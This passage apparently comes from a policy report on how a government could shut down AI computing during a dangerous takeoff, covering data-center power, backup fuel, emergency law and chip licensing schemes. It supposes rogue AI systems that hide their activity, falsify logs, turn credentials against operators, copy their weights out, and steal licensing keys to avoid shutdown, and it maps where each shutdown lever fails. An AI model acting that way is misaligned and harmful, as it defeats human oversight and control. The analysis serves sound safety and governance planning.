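A developer that owns its data centers has no landlord who could lock it out, but it usually still buys electricity from a utility. Batteries, generators and sometimes a whole power plant can keep the chips running without the utility, so cutting off its electricity may not stop them, even though this looks like the simplest way for a government to intervene.

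### From the transmission line to the chip

A large AI data center gets its power from a high-voltage transmission line. A substation at the edge of the site lowers the voltage, and switchgear (a set of large switches and breakers) divides the power among the buildings. Inside each building, the power passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which contains batteries, and then goes to the server racks. The site's generators connect between the substation and the batteries.

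| Where to cut | Who controls it | Typical speed once someone acts | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation breaker | The utility, sometimes on the grid operator's instruction | Under a tenth of a second | Everything with backup power |
| Site switchgear | The data center operator | Seconds | Everything with backup power |
| Fuel for the generators | Fuel companies, the gas utility and the operator | Minutes for a gas valve, days for diesel | Everything still on the grid |
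| Output of the batteries | The operator | Under a second | Other halls |
| Individual racks | The operator | Seconds by software, hours by hand | Other racks |

To reliably stop the computing at once, a government has to cut the power between the backup batteries and the computers, and the switches for that are inside the building. Many data halls have an emergency power-off button for firefighters, which also disconnects the batteries. If the operator won't cooperate, the government has to get someone into the building to press it.

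A government would also need to cut power at many sites because, as Scribner points out, powerful AI systems run across many machines and can't be shut down from a single point.

### What happens when the power fails

When the grid supply fails, a server's own power supply keeps it running for 10 to 20 milliseconds. The batteries take over within that time and typically last a few minutes. The diesel generators start in 10 to 15 seconds and usually carry the whole site within a minute, so the chips run without interruption if everything works.

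If the backup fails, a training run loses only the work it has done since its last checkpoint. A run that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes would lose 15 minutes of work on average. Batteries can prevent even that. For a model with a trillion parameters, the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training take up about 14 terabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with storage that could absorb 2 terabytes a second, and at that speed saving a checkpoint would take

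14 / 2 = 7 seconds.

Developers design training runs to recover from interruptions because interruptions are common. Meta counted 466 in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, yet the run still spent over 90 percent of that time training. Automated researchers can also resume their work from saved files and notes. A power cut therefore delays research by about as long as the power stays off, plus some hours to restart.

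An accident in northern Virginia on July 22, 2026 showed that disconnecting data centers from the grid can have little effect on their computing. Nearly 4 gigawatts of data centers left the grid and switched to their own backup generation, according to PJM (2026), which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C. The load disappeared within seconds, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts the lost load at 3.8 gigawatts and reports that it was the largest such event in PJM's history.

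The data centers disconnected without being ordered to, because their equipment reacted to a disturbance on the transmission system. In a smaller event in July 2024, data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts in the same area disconnected for the same reason. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, found that some backup systems count dips in voltage. After three dips within a minute, they disconnect from the grid and stay disconnected until a technician reconnects them.

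### The Brown University ladder

Colgan and colleagues at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab list cutting the power as the last of six escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company deploying the model | The system hides what it does, or nobody is watching closely |
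| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
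| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

A government would reach the last step only if the developer refused to act, the developer had lost control, the system had turned its own credentials and monitoring against its operators, or nobody could agree in time that there was an emergency. Colgan and colleagues add that a hostile system would try to bring about all four.

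They deliberately consider a moderate danger because, they reason, people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened. Their example is the cyber agent with falsified logs described earlier. It runs on rented capacity in a colocation data center, a building whose owner leases space to many customers. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees from its victims, which include utilities and hospitals. The hardware is in an identifiable place, but no developer can switch off the software.

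Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is physically running, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. If private companies won't act voluntarily, they see the courts as the realistic option and cutting power as a weak fallback at best. They criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. That criticism applies fairly well to the AI Kill Switch Act, which relies on companies to disable their own software and, as DW notes, involves no physical switch.

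The law is the main obstacle to cutting a data center's electricity, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Electricity rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people far away. American utilities generally serve customers under terms that state regulators approve, and those terms list the grounds for disconnection, such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring. A utility that cut off a data center for any other reason could face a large claim for damages.

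Colgan and colleagues are probably right about what officials could lawfully do, but an unlawful or legally doubtful order might still work. In June, Anthropic withdrew its models within hours of receiving a letter whose legal basis many lawyers questioned. Utilities depend on regulators for their income and might be just as reluctant to refuse the president. But the June letter threatened penalties under a specific statute, and a utility could ask which statute it would be violating by keeping a customer connected.

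In a takeoff inside a leading lab, officials would also already know where the lab's largest data centers were, so the hardware would be much easier to find than an escaped agent. Backup power and the legal problem would still be obstacles to cutting the electricity.

### Federal orders that move data centers onto generators

The US government can act quickly in an electricity shortage. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary connections and direct the generation and delivery of power in an emergency, without notice or a hearing. Congress wrote the provision for wartime nearly 90 years ago, according to E&E News' *DOE plays out worst-case scenarios for US grid*. Ari Peskoe of Harvard told Spotlight PA (2026) that the government has generally used it to let power plants run as much as they can, exempt from the usual pollution rules.

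In 2026 the Energy Department began using it on customers as well:

- During a winter storm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorized PJM, the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the utility Duke Energy to tell data centers to turn on their backup generators (Fortune (2026) reported that over a million people were without power).
- In July, as a heat wave pushed demand toward PJM's 2006 record of 165,563 megawatts, PJM got approval to curtail data centers "as a last resort", according to DiGangi (2026), in *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, explains that the aim was to free up power for air conditioning.
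- An October order let a power distributor direct large customers to backup power if necessary, as Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*.

These orders are the closest thing to a federal power to take a data center off the grid, but they would not stop a takeoff. They are meant to free electricity for other customers, and a data center can do that equally well by running its chips on diesel or by turning them off. If the government used one against a lab with working generators, the lab's research could continue at full speed until the fuel ran out.

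Section 202(c) also probably doesn't apply to a dangerous AI system. It covers shortages of electricity, sudden increases in demand and "other causes". A government lawyer could argue that a dangerous AI system is another cause, but a court would probably limit those words to problems with electricity supply, because that is what the rest of the sentence is about.

A different provision, added by Congress in 2015, lets the president declare a grid security emergency when a cyberattack threatens the electronics that the grid depends on. The Energy Secretary can then order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. The provision might cover an AI system attacking the grid, but it would be hard to apply to one designing its successor.

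### Curtailment in Texas and at PJM

Texas has gone furthest toward installing a physical switch. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires utilities to have equipment that can curtail new customers with a demand of at least 75 megawatts if they connect after 2025. Utilities must be able to do this when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders forced outages, though some critical customers are exempt. In a grid emergency, ERCOT can also require large customers with enough backup generation to use it or reduce their demand.

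The switch is therefore in place before an emergency, and the utility can use it without the customer's help. But the law allows its use only to protect the grid, and it doesn't cover data centers that connected earlier. Texas could extend the law to AI emergencies fairly easily, since new sites would already have the expensive equipment. The switch would still not cut power from a data center's own generators.

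PJM's experience shows how hard it is to create a similar power through federal regulation. In July 2026 its board proposed reducing the power supply to data centers and other large customers during shortages if no new generation had been built to match their demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). In October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, rejected most of PJM's plan. It found that the curtailment scheme intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

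Both objections could apply to an AI shutdown rule. The Federal Power Act leaves retail service largely to the states, and regulators would have to justify treating AI data centers differently from a steel mill that uses as much power. The ruling does not stop the Energy Department from issuing emergency orders, and Congress could pass a law giving the federal government new authority. Without such a law, the federal government would depend on the states where the data centers are.

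In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review. Other filings covered flexible demand and rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These reforms are meant to connect data centers faster and more fairly, so they would add little to a government's ability to stop a data center.

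### How long a disconnected site keeps running

Data centers differ widely in how long they can run on backup power. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and operators commonly store enough for one to three days. Many also have contracts with several suppliers for priority fuel deliveries.

Take a site that draws 100 megawatts and has enough diesel to run at full power for 48 hours. Its generators burn about 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so it needs

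100 × 70 = 7,000 gallons an hour,

and its tanks hold 336,000 gallons. A tanker truck carries about 8,000 gallons. One delivery roughly every 70 minutes, or 21 a day, would keep the site running indefinitely.

The operator could also make the fuel last longer by switching off some of the chips.

| Power used | Fuel lasts | Energy available in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 2 days | 4,800 megawatt-hours |
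| 50 megawatts | 4 days | 4,800 megawatt-hours |
| 10 megawatts | 20 days | 4,800 megawatt-hours |

Rationing fuel lets a data center run for longer but adds little to the total computing it can do, because the tanks hold the same amount of energy either way. The operator could get more computing mainly by saving the fuel for its newest chips, which do more work per watt.

If research is running at ten times its earlier pace, two days on diesel generators allow 20 days of ordinary progress. That adds fairly little to the 180 days of progress a developer would already have made during an 18-day government response. The two days matter much more if the AI system is trying to escape, because copying a one-terabyte file of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. A government that suspects an escape should therefore cut the network connections before it cuts the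 power.

Police could stop fuel trucks at the gate, which would work best against the largest sites. A data center the size of Colossus 2 (946 megawatts) would need about 200 truckloads of diesel a day, not counting cooling. A small site is harder to cut off from fuel. When Hurricane Sandy flooded the fuel pumps of a building in lower Manhattan in 2012, staff and customers of one hosting company kept their servers online by carrying buckets of diesel up 17 flights of stairs.

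Some of the newest AI data centers would stop much sooner than the one in the example. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the grid connection at its Fairwater site in Atlanta is so reliable that the AI chips there can do without on-site generators and batteries. Training runs can tolerate occasional outages, so paying for full backup makes less sense than it does for a bank's computers. At a site without backup power, the utility could stop the chips in well under a second.

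Other developers are instead generating their own power because they can't get enough from the grid. Elon Musk's xAI ran dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data center. OpenAI's site in Abilene has a gas plant of about 360 megawatts, roughly 30 percent of the 1.2 gigawatts planned there. Early in 2026, the research firm Cleanview counted 46 planned American data centers whose developers intended to build their own power supply. These made up about 30 percent of planned US capacity, though many planned data centers never get built.

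McKibben's *My native intelligence considers AI data centers* cites an estimate by the campaign group Urgewald that about 37 percent of the gas-plant capacity proposed in the last two years is linked to data centers. Some of those plants will supply the public grid, so the figure doesn't show what share of data centers have their own plants.

An on-site gas plant can run for as long as it has gas. Most depend on a pipeline because gas is hard to store in large quantities. Closing the pipeline's valve could stop the plant within minutes unless it could switch to stored diesel. A government that wanted to cut power to data centers with their own gas plants would need authority over the gas supply as well as the grid.

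Suppose a developer has 20 percent of its chips at sites without backup power, 50 percent at sites with two days of diesel and 30 percent at sites with their own gas plants. If utilities disconnected every site at once and police blocked fuel deliveries, 20 percent of the chips would be off on the first day and 70 percent from the third day onward. If the developer's research were fully automated, it would continue at 30 percent of its previous effort until someone also shut off the gas.

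### The case for building the lever in advance

Most of these problems are easier to solve before a data center opens. A developer waiting for a grid connection has a strong reason to accept conditions, and including a switch in a new building costs far less than rebuilding an old one to add it. A state could require a switch downstream of the batteries and generators, along with an up-to-date record of the site's backup power, fuel and critical customers. It could also test the switch, as it tests fire alarms. If all new chips went into such sites, the rule would cover about 60 percent of computing power after a year, the same share as a rule for new chips.

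Utilities already treat some computing differently from other uses of electricity. Hydro-Québec, for example, has a separate rate category for cryptocurrency mining and can charge a customer who connects for another purpose and then mines. Enforcing conditions on AI sites would still require inspectors, because a utility can measure how much power a building uses but not what its chips are computing.

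*Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) recommends mechanical breakers that have no internet connection and trip automatically in an emergency. Keeping the switch offline is a good idea, because hackers or an AI system could otherwise tamper with it. The automatic trigger is harder to defend. A breaker can respond to an electrical fault, but this one would need an electrical or mechanical signal that reliably indicates a dangerous AI, and when a danger is rare, most alarms are false. A sealed switch that two officials must operate by hand would be slower but much less likely to cause an accidental blackout.

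*Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that faster ways to shut down data centers may help only a little if AI capabilities grow too quickly for people to notice. This is a fair objection to relying on shutdowns alone, but preparing for them would still shorten the response to any danger that people did notice.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines extreme measures that a country might take on its own against an AI that had spread around the world, such as shutting down the global internet or using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. Vermeer finds that taking these measures at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient, and favors planning before a crisis.

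### Hospitals, households and the grid

A power cut stops everything in the building. In the Brown example, cutting power to the colocation center to stop the agent could also shut down other customers' computers, perhaps including ones that a hospital needs to fight off the agent's attack. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, knocked more than 600 public services offline, and restoring all of them took weeks. Cutting power to large sites that only train AI models would cause much less of this harm. At mixed sites, operators could wire critical customers separately so that they would keep power during an ordered shutdown.

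Diesel generators pollute the air around them, and after a storm a data center might compete with hospitals for fuel deliveries. If the order is meant to stop AI research, letting the site run on diesel for two days would cause these problems while the research continued.

The main danger to households elsewhere on the grid is that data centers are cut off suddenly. Power plants have to match demand from moment to moment, so when a large customer disconnects, voltage and frequency rise until operators or automatic controls reduce generation. In one such event on July 22, lights flickered from Washington to Chicago, according to 404 Media. The design company ZURB reports that the grid took 11 minutes to settle. PJM's operators coped, but David Souder, who runs its system operations, called such events "unsustainable", and this was the third in two years. A government that disconnected every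 large AI site at once could remove far more load than was lost on July 22.

PJM wants to require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances, and FERC has raised concerns about the lack of rules on how fast large customers may change their demand. A rule on the speed of changes would help with an AI shutdown, because an operator that can lower its demand steadily can also stop its chips without disturbing the grid. In a takeoff running at ten times the usual pace, lowering demand steadily over an hour would allow about five hours' worth of ordinary progress, because on average half the chips would still be running. It would also give a hostile operator or AI system an hour's warning, so a government that needs surprise might have to cut the power faster and accept some flickering lights.

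## Switching off AI chips remotely

Cutting a data center's electricity requires someone at a utility, at a pipeline or inside the building, but a switch built into the chips would not. The switch would also work even if the data center had backup batteries and generators, and it could stop the AI chips while leaving the building's other computers running.

Engineers have proposed chips that stop when they receive an authenticated command, and chips that stop unless they keep receiving signed licenses. Each license is a short digital message that permits a limited amount of further work.

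### How a license works

A stop command is faster, since it could reach a connected chip in less than a second. But a developer that wanted to keep its chips running could block the command by disconnecting them from the outside network, and so could an AI system that controlled the network. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) chooses licenses because no "off" signal can reliably reach chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place.

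Petrie's design has six steps:

1. The designer builds the licensing authority's public key into the chip. A public key can check a signature but can't create one. The authority keeps the matching private key, which creates the signatures.
2. The chip generates a long random number, and the owner sends it to the authority as a request.
3. The authority decides whether the owner may go on using the chip. If so, it signs the number with its private key and sends back the result, which is the license.
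4. The chip checks the signature. A license is valid only for that random number, so the owner can't reuse it or give it to another chip.
5. The chip adds an allowance to an internal counter and subtracts from it with every operation.
6. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until a new license arrives.

The authority only has to withhold its signature to stop the chips. It doesn't need a network connection to them during the crisis, and an owner who cuts the connection only makes renewal harder. In normal times, a data center without internet access can still renew its licenses, because someone can carry the requests and licenses in and out on a storage device. Engineers therefore call the method offline licensing.

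The counter measures work, and it doesn't run down while a chip is idle. In Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, an earlier version of the idea, the example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. An H100 running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds,

or just under seven days. A developer that expected a refusal could run its chips part-time to make the allowance last longer, but as with rationed diesel, it would get no more computing out of it. A clock that measured calendar time would prevent this, but it would have to keep accurate time even when the chip had no power.

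In the 2025 design, the counter also resets to zero whenever a chip powers on. This would make a power cut much more useful to a government, because a cut that outlasted the backup power would leave every chip needing a new license.

### How quickly a refusal takes effect

Suppose that licenses last 14 days and that chips renew on staggered dates, so one-fourteenth of them need a new license each day. If the authority stops renewing, half the chips are off after 7 days and all of them after 14. In general, with licenses lasting D days, the share of chips that have stopped after t days is

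t / D

and the chips together still do as much work as the whole fleet would do in D/2 days. At a fully automated lab where research runs at ten times its earlier pace, and progress is proportional to the chips still working, the delay costs the following:

| License length | Half the chips off | All chips off | Ordinary progress made after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 150 days |
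| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days | 70 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 35 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 5 days |

These delays add to the time officials take to notice the danger and agree on a response. A 14-day license would be a slow way to stop a two-month takeoff, but a one-day license would be fast enough for most purposes.

The table is also optimistic because it assumes that owners renew at the last moment. A sensible owner would renew earlier, since otherwise any fault in the licensing service would stop some of its chips. If chips renew when their 14-day licenses are half used, the service can fail for a week without stopping any of them. But the same margin means that refusing renewals has no effect for the first 7 days, and half the chips are still running after 10.5 days.

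If chips ran on one-day licenses renewed at the halfway point, a 12-hour failure to renew them would start shutting down chips everywhere. In December 2018, a similar failure, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software, cut off mobile data for tens of millions of customers in Britain and Japan, most of them for more than half a day. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup channel.

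Slowing an unlicensed chip is less brittle than stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses as temporary passwords for a set amount of computation, after which a chip either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. A chip running at a tenth of its speed could keep an essential service going through an outage. But an automated lab whose chips were slowed that much would still have a tenth of its research effort, which may be too much.

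The authority could combine the two designs. A stop command would halt the chips that their owners left connected, and expiring licenses would eventually halt the rest.

Staggering the license expiry dates within each site would also disrupt jobs that need many chips at once sooner. If all the licenses at a site expired on the same day, a developer could move its most important work to whichever site's licenses expired last. With staggered 14-day licenses, only 29 percent of eight-chip servers would still have all eight chips working two days after renewals were refused, assuming the dates within a server were independent. The developer could physically rearrange chips or use incomplete servers, but that would take time.

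### Firmware, enclosures and thousands of locks

Two American reports brought offline licensing into policy debates in 2024, one from the research organization RAND and the other from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Both were responding to the export controls on China. A chip that needed regular licenses would be worth little to a smuggler, so the government might safely allow more sales of it. RAND also proposed limiting which chips could connect to one another, to prevent buyers from combining small orders into a supercomputer. Neither report described a particular mechanism in detail.

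Petrie supplied one later that year, and it required no new hardware. The licensing rules would go into firmware, the basic software that starts and controls a chip. Each license would specify one chip, a number of clock cycles and a serial number that could be used only once. Public documentation for Nvidia's H100 suggested that the chip already had the necessary security features. Petrie thought a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six months. In the best case, he thought, both new chips and chips already sold could have the system within a year. Hardware versions would take two to four years.

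This is the only proposal that could reach chips already in use, but it is also the easiest to get around. Petrie acknowledges that the design is vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. If a single firmware release has a flaw, attackers could also exploit it indefinitely on chips that never install the fix.

In 2021 Nvidia limited how well some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, partly through firmware. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one card, and by 2022 miners had found ways around the limits on the others. Petrie argues that licensing would be simpler because the chip wouldn't have to detect what it was computing. That is true, but licensing wouldn't protect the system against the company's own mistakes.

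The firmware design lets the authority issue licenses in advance, so a chip owner could also stockpile them for a period when the authority was refusing new ones. Petrie proposes making the chip prove that it has used its old licenses before it gets more. The random number in the 2025 design makes stockpiling much harder, because the authority signs each request as it comes in and can see if a chip asks too often.

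*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, is broader in scope. It covers chips that can prove how their owners are using them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the two main components: a "guarantee processor" that checks the AI chip's activity against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. If someone tries to break in, the enclosure can permanently disable the chip.

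Rules on what chips may run would be far more useful for slowing a takeoff than a simple off switch. With rules, a government could block a company's large training runs while letting it keep serving customers, whereas refusing a license would stop both. But the rules would also have to separate automated AI research from ordinary use, which would be hard because a lab's automated researchers mostly do the same kind of computing as a customer's coding assistant.

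Petrie's embedded off-switch is a simple switch designed to be very hard to remove. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits that check licenses independently. Each circuit would also perform some simple task that the chip needs, so bypassing one would risk breaking the chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of them on every chip. Each circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

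| Proposal | Where the control sits | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie, 2024 | Firmware | Could cover chips already sold | Flawed updates and physical attacks |
| Petrie and colleagues, 2025 | Separate processor in a sealed enclosure | Can enforce rules about use | More complicated to design and audit |
| Petrie, 2025 | Thousands of circuits within the chip | No single lock to break | Works only on future chips |

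Petrie designed the embedded switch mainly to resist a secret billion-dollar project without state backing, and treats a government with physical access to the chips as the harder case. An American developer defying its own government would probably fall between the two. It would have money and engineers, but would have to alter thousands of chips within weeks, possibly while inspectors and its own staff were watching.

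### How long the rollout takes

Suppose that every new chip carries the switch from a certain date and that nobody retires old chips. If the stock of compute grows G-fold a year, chips without the switch make up

1 / Gᵗ

of it after t years. The table uses the two growth rates for the world's stock from earlier and the roughly fourfold annual growth of OpenAI's own computing power.

| Time since the rule took effect | World stock, 2.5-fold growth | World stock, 4.6-fold growth | One developer, fourfold growth |
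|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% without the switch | 22% | 25% |
| 2 years | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| 3 years | 6% | 1% | 2% |

A takeoff is most likely to happen at one of the leading developers. Their chip stocks grow fastest, so newer chips with the switch would make up most of their stock sooner than at other developers. A developer that wanted to avoid the switch could try to buy up older chips without it, although a government could watch for such purchases.

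The percentages of chips without the switch fall only because the rest of the stock grows. If a rule took effect now, around 35 million H100 equivalents would lack the switch and could still run in two years. If algorithms kept doubling in efficiency every six months, those chips could by then do what 560 million could do today. Coverage of 84 percent could be very helpful to a state that wanted to prevent a rival from catching up with a licensed lab, but it would do much less for a state worried about what any developer could do with a given amount of research.

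Petrie points out that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture. If the first equipped chips shipped two years from now, the stock without the switch would by then have grown 6.25-fold, to nearly 220 million H100 equivalents. Its share of the total would fall to 40 percent three years from now and 6 percent five years from now. A firmware version could partly make up for the delay if a law or warranty terms made owners install it.

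### What companies already use

Commercial products already use the basic method. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by installing a signed license. Nvidia's software for dividing a GPU among virtual machines gets a temporary license from a server (one day by default) and reduces performance if it can't renew it. Nvidia designed this to collect payment, and because it runs in software on the customer's own machines, a determined owner could get around it. But it shows that large numbers of machines can renew licenses automatically with little human attention.

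Nobody has shown that such a switch would withstand a frontier developer's attempts to bypass it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in a plan for a worldwide pause but concede that the measures requiring hardware changes are the furthest from ready.

Location verification has gone further. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies ("neoclouds") outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025 that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, which would be less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA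 Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

The tool judges location partly from communication delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a message from a known server within one millisecond, it is at most about 100 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. An owner can delay a chip's answer but can't speed it up, so a smuggled chip can't appear closer to the server than it is, as long as the chip can prove its identity and nobody has moved the server. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building.

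Fleet Intelligence verifies where a chip is but does not disable it. A licensing authority would still need something like it, because the signature system can prove which chip sent a request, but the authority also has to know who has that chip before deciding whether to refuse the request. If an inspection found chips missing, the authority could stop renewing their licenses without finding them.

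### Chip-security bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of tracking compulsory. It is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had signaled his support for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed. Congress had not released the text of the defense package by December 4. The chip bills have a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

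The other two bills mostly concern supply. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips over the internet. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

The Chip Security Act is meant to detect diverted chips and would not create a remote switch. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware, and periodic audits of the buyer's site would also count. During that first year, the department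 could require only techniques that were already feasible when the bill became law.

Rehman objects that the deadlines are too long and that periodic audits give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The objection to audits is sound, since nuclear inspectors give short notice for the same reason. A more basic limit in a domestic takeoff is that the requirement covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not apply to a laboratory's chips in Texas.

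The industry questions whether even tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is easier to believe because the use of Fleet Intelligence became mandatory two weeks later.

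In 2025 a US lawmaker suggested combining location verification with restrictions on whether a chip could start up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. This proposal is closer to a real off switch, since a chip that won't start in the wrong place already has most of the mechanism needed to block startup for other reasons. But the Chip Security Act, as the committee passed it, does not require startup restrictions.

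### Would the switch be a target?

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, rejects remote kill switches, arguing that a hard-wired one is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's chips run hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic systems as well as AI models, so whoever seized control of such a switch could do enormous damage.

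This objection is much stronger against a stop command than against a license, because anyone who stole the key that signs stop commands could shut down every chip that obeys it. A stolen license key could only be used to keep chips running, which would defeat the purpose of the switch but wouldn't turn off any scanners. A rule could also cover only the large AI chips that go into data centers and leave out the ones in medical equipment.

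An attacker could still use licenses to cause a shutdown by blocking renewals or destroying the authority's keys. The attacker would have to block renewals until the existing licenses ran out, so with 14-day licenses, the authority would have days to find another channel for sending them. Petrie acknowledges that destroying every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Even with backups, making most AI chips depend on a few keys would create a weakness that does not exist today.

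Theft of the licensing keys is the more likely failure. In early 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and stole certificates that the company had used to sign software. Other attackers soon used them to make malicious programs look legitimate. An AI system that wanted to avoid a shutdown would have good reason to steal the licensing keys or trick the people who hold them. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to approve each license.

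Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the authorities to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The best-known one, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. For AI chips, this is stronger evidence that owners might evade a remote switch than that outsiders might take control of it. It also supports Reber's broader point that a government's mistakes in designing a hardware control can last for years, because circuits are hard to correct after manufacture.

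Licensing would need a channel out of the data center, which an AI system might use to leak data from an otherwise offline site. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes per request. If 100,000 chips each made two requests a day, they would send out 2 gigabytes a day. Even if the system could replace all of that with its own data, leaking a one-terabyte weights file would take 500 days. A stolen password would fit in a single request, however, so the owner would still need to inspect outgoing data.

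### Chinese buyers and Nvidia's interests

Nvidia had a commercial reason to be so emphatic. Shortly before Reber's article, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden access points (Kicevski, *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*, 2025). Reber was trying to reassure both regulators and the public, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

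A mandatory American switch would confirm the suspicion that American chips can be turned off remotely. Chinese buyers would turn to Huawei more quickly, and other countries might ask why Washington should be able to turn off their data centers. Each sale lost to a chipmaker without a switch would mean fewer chips abroad that Washington could turn off. American developers are less likely to change suppliers, because they need the best chips and have few other places to buy them. Losing Chinese sales also matters less than it did in 2025, since Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter.

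Much of Reber's argument is about secrecy. He objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and contrasts them with optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. An openly published licensing system would address the secrecy, because buyers would know about it and outside experts could examine the design. But it can't meet his objection about consent, because a switch that users could disable would be no use against a developer that had decided to ignore the government.

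### Who signs the licenses

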